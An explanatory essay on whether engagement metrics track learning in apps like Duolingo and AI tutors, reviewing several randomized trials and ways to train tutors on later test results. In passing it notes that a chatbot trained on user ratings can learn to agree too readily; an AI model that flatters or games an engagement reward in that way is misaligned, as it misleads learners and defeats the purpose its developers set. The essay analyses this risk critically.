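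Reminders also lose their effect when people see them too often, so Duolingo lowers the score of a recently used reminder and lets the penalty fade along the forgetting curve it uses for words. If the penalty starts at 4 points and halves every seven days, it falls to 1 point after two weeks.

Duolingo reports that within weeks more learners were completing lessons more often, and that the system was especially good at bringing back new learners, tens of thousands of whom returned. These results show higher engagement, but they don't show that people learned more. A completed lesson is a better target than an opened app, but learners can protect a streak by completing the easiest lesson available.

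### What Duolingo reports now

Duolingo continues to publish detailed usage figures. Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo Daily Active Users Reach 58.7 Million As Retention Hits Record 84%* (2026) reports that 84% of current daily users return the next day, about one percentage point more than a year earlier. The company tests hundreds of changes to the app and gives more users the ones that improve retention, learning outcomes and monetisation.

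Learning is therefore officially one of the criteria. Management has also said that it is emphasising teaching quality more and limiting experiments meant to raise revenue, according to StockStory's *DUOL Q3 Deep Dive* (2025). But outsiders can't tell from a list of three criteria whether the company would keep a change that raises retention by 1% and lowers test scores by 1%.

Duolingo has some evidence that its courses teach. Settles and Meeder cite a 2012 study that equated 34 hours of Duolingo with a full semester of university Spanish. But a study of a whole course can't show whether a particular reminder, streak or game feature helped people learn or only kept them using the app.

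### Practice scores and exam scores

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) describes an experiment in a Turkish high school that measured practice and learning separately. Some students practised maths problems with ordinary GPT-4, others with a version that gave hints without revealing the answers, and a third group without AI. All of them later took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the practice results.

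| | Practice problems solved | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | +48% | −17% |
| Chatbot that gives hints | +127% | Harm largely avoided |

The changes are relative to the students without AI. A developer who rewarded a chatbot for correct practice answers would prefer the ordinary version to no chatbot, and would make students worse at maths. The same reward would rank the hint-giving version highest, which puts the two chatbots in the right order. But it would greatly exaggerate the benefit, because the hint-giving version more than doubled practice scores without a comparable gain on the test.

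Students apparently used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch, but that doesn't always happen when a chatbot has no restrictions. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students study textbook material for an exam and paid them for good results. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and unrestricted access worked better than making students read on their own first. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates who had used ordinary AI tools to study an unfamiliar topic scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without AI, and the gain was still there a week later.

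The kind of work may explain the difference. A student who has a chatbot solve an equation misses the practice they needed, but an explanation of a confusing paragraph gives the student something to remember. The students preparing for a paid exam also had a reason to make sure they understood the material.

### Three larger trials

In 2026, researchers reported larger trials of access to AI tutors from Sierra Leone, Tennessee and the University of Maryland. The trials show how use and learning can differ. They can't show what retraining a tutor on engagement does, because none of them compared a tutor before and after a developer had retrained it that way.

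| Trial | Use of the AI | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, eight weeks | About 15 hours per student | +0.26 on a maths test |
| Tennessee, two school years | Typical student messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | +0.06 to +0.08 per year on a maths test |
| University of Maryland, one semester | About 15% of students used it at all | −0.29 to −0.37 in final grades |

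In Sierra Leone, Google and its partner Fab AI randomly assigned 48 maths classrooms, with 1,763 students, either to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half their lessons or to continue as usual (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). In the Gemini classrooms, teachers planned each lesson, had students work in pairs with the chatbot, and then led a class discussion. An outside firm wrote and gave the tests. Classes used the chatbot for more than the 12 hours requested, and 69% of students reached 12 hours.

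The gain of 0.26 would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice as large. The result applies to the whole package of lesson plans, pair work, devices and AI.

Stronger students benefited more. The estimated gain in the trial was about 0.06 for a student who began one standard deviation below average and 0.45 for a student who began one standard deviation above it. More use by everyone would probably widen the gap between stronger and weaker students.

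The report also says that students who used Guided Learning more benefited more, and gives the gain as 0.016 per hour. But that figure is roughly the overall gain divided by the average number of hours, so it isn't separate evidence that a sixteenth hour would help as much as the first.

The Tennessee trial gave students an AI tutor without requiring them to talk to it. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied remedial maths sessions in 18 middle schools. They randomly assigned one or two grades in each school to practise on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which often included other maths software.

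Students in the Khan Academy group practised on it for about 30 extra minutes a week. Their gains were similar to what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy without AI, perhaps because they used the AI tutor so little. Although 96% tried the tutor, the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

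In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, which had no detectable effect on how often students messaged it. A company could probably increase the number of messages by rewarding the tutor for getting replies, but since most replies contained no mathematics, the extra ones might not either.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan emphasises a larger figure of 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. This is reasonable for students who stay in the programme, since many left the remedial sessions as their scores improved. But it measures the effect of the whole programme, and the AI tutor was only one part of that.

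The Maryland result looks the most alarming and is the hardest to believe. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors, with 2,379 students, to courses with or without a study assistant built on GPT-4o. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and recorded participation in activities such as quizzes and discussions by 0.90. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29, which wasn't significant at the usual 5% level.

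But only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it once. If the whole fall of 0.29 came from the students who used it, each would have lost an average of

0.29 / 0.15 = 1.9 standard deviations

That would take an average student to the bottom 3% of the class, and it is hardly plausible that a few questions to a chatbot would do this. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, makes a similar objection. He also points out that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in tutor mode, which guides students to an answer, while the rest had it answer directly. Access might have changed how instructors taught, but there were only 30 instructors, so a few strict graders in one group could also explain much of the difference.

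The university's provost told Inside Higher Ed that the study had no clear findings (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). The university has held back a wider release, which seems sensible, given a worrying result that nobody can yet explain.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports the opposite result, a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. The results evidently depend so much on what the tool does and how teachers use it that "access to AI" is a poor description of a treatment.

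### Why harder practice can teach more

Effective practice can feel unsuccessful. In 1885, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported experiments on himself in memorising sequences of nonsense syllables. According to Settles and Meeder, he could accurately recite 12-syllable sequences after a day of cramming, but half as many repetitions spread over three days worked about as well.

Ebbinghaus tested only himself, and he measured recall, not how the practice felt. The forgetting curve suggests why the more efficient schedule would feel worse. If a word has a half-life of one day, a learner who repeats it after a minute will almost certainly get it right, while one who waits until the next day will get it wrong half the time. The learner who crams has good reason to feel that the session is going well, although the correct answers mainly show that a minute isn't long enough to forget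 the word.

An app that trained on session ratings or correct answers could therefore learn to repeat words too soon, much as a chatbot trained on ratings can learn to agree too readily. Half-life regression avoids rewarding easy answers, but it doesn't capture the benefit of spacing because its inputs include the number of right and wrong answers but not the time between them. A correct answer after a minute raises the estimated half-life as much as one after a week.

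Harder practice isn't necessarily better. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a maths experiment that tested a mastery rule, which set students a goal of three correct answers in a row. More students reached that goal, but the rule alone didn't improve their results on a later test. AI help after a mistake made the next attempt more likely to succeed and increased the time students spent on each question it covered. Combining the rule with AI help produced the most encouraging results on the later test, though the gains were only marginally significant. Students seem to benefit from effort when it leads them to understand the mistake.

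### A learner who quits learns nothing

A company can reasonably reply that the best lesson is useless if nobody takes it. Suppose the amount somebody learns is

learning = hours of use × learning per hour

A change that raises hours of use by 20% increases total learning as long as it lowers learning per hour by less than 1 − 1/1.2, or about 17%. Adding a streak or a cartoon owl could easily meet that condition.

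Low use is a common problem in educational software. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes the "five-percent problem", the rule of thumb that only about one student in twenty uses such a tool as directed. LA School Report describes an AI tutoring programme in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, when they were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions. Better tutoring could not have helped those students much.

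Barshay also reports on Goblins, an AI maths tutor that 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona could use. The half who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less. The students weren't randomly assigned to use it more, so the keener ones may have been better at maths anyway.

Better evidence comes from trials that increase use and then test learning, but their results differ. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* describes an experiment in 83 government schools in India that gave schools more structure and supervision for using Khan Academy. Students learned much more. But Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in which human tutors encouraged children to use a reading platform more, and achievement didn't rise.

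Learning a language requires some engagement, and increasing it is most likely to help people who would otherwise stop. Duolingo's success in keeping new learners is therefore easier to defend than getting someone to add another day to a two-year streak. For the same reason, retention is a more reasonable target for a language course than for a companion chatbot, provided that somebody checks whether the people who return are learning.

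### Training on later test results

A developer could avoid much of this problem by using later test results as the reward. Half-life regression already does something similar on a small scale. This works because every Duolingo exercise doubles as a test, and most words come up again within days or weeks.

Even this signal leaves out people who quit, since they never take the next test. Suppose 60 learners remember 80% of their words and another 40 remember 55%, for an average of 70%. If a new version drives away the weaker 40, average recall rises to 80%, although nobody has learned more. This would matter little for estimating a half-life, but a great deal if Duolingo used average recall to decide which lessons to keep.

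A tutoring system from Chung and colleagues uses reinforcement learning to choose how hard the next problem should be. *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* (Needleman, 2026) describes their test of it in a five-month Python course across 10 high schools in Taipei. All students had the same chatbot and course materials. One group received problems in a fixed sequence from easy to hard, while the other received a sequence that an algorithm adjusted using each student's performance and conversations with the tutor. The algorithm can use these signals during the course, without waiting for a final exam. The students had volunteered, and many were highly motivated, so The Hechinger Report cautions that the approach may not work as well for those who are behind.

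Other researchers use test results to compare finished tutors. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and measured their improvement on material from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. The researchers invited about 70,000 students to find participants, which suggests how much more work it takes to measure learning than to collect thumbs-up ratings.

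For a large company, the time needed to measure learning is a bigger obstacle than the number of students needed. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting an improvement of 0.05 standard deviations in exam scores takes 6,400 students per version, while detecting a rise in next-day return from 84% to 84.5% takes about 86,000. Duolingo has more than enough users for either test, but it can measure next-day return within a day, whereas the 6,400 students have to study for weeks and then sit an exam. In schools, sample size is also an obstacle, because researchers usually have to assign whole classes rather than individual students. The Sierra Leone trial had 1,763 students, but its result was only about as precise as a simple comparison of 300 students assigned individually.

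It is also hard to tell from a test score which parts of the tutoring worked. In Sierra Leone, students and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages, about 130 for each student in the Gemini classes, and each student took one final test. A reward based on that score would give the same credit to a helpful question and to a confusing explanation an hour later. Averaging over many students can separate the two effects, but only with far more test results than these trials produce.

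Google's researchers plan to link specific tutoring moves to learning in future trials. If they succeed, a developer could train a reward model on test results instead of waiting for each exam. But tutors give more hints to students who are struggling, so a model trained on ordinary records could wrongly score hints as harmful. To avoid this, the developer would have to randomly vary what the tutor does after a mistake, such as by giving some students a hint and others a worked solution, and test them all a few weeks later.
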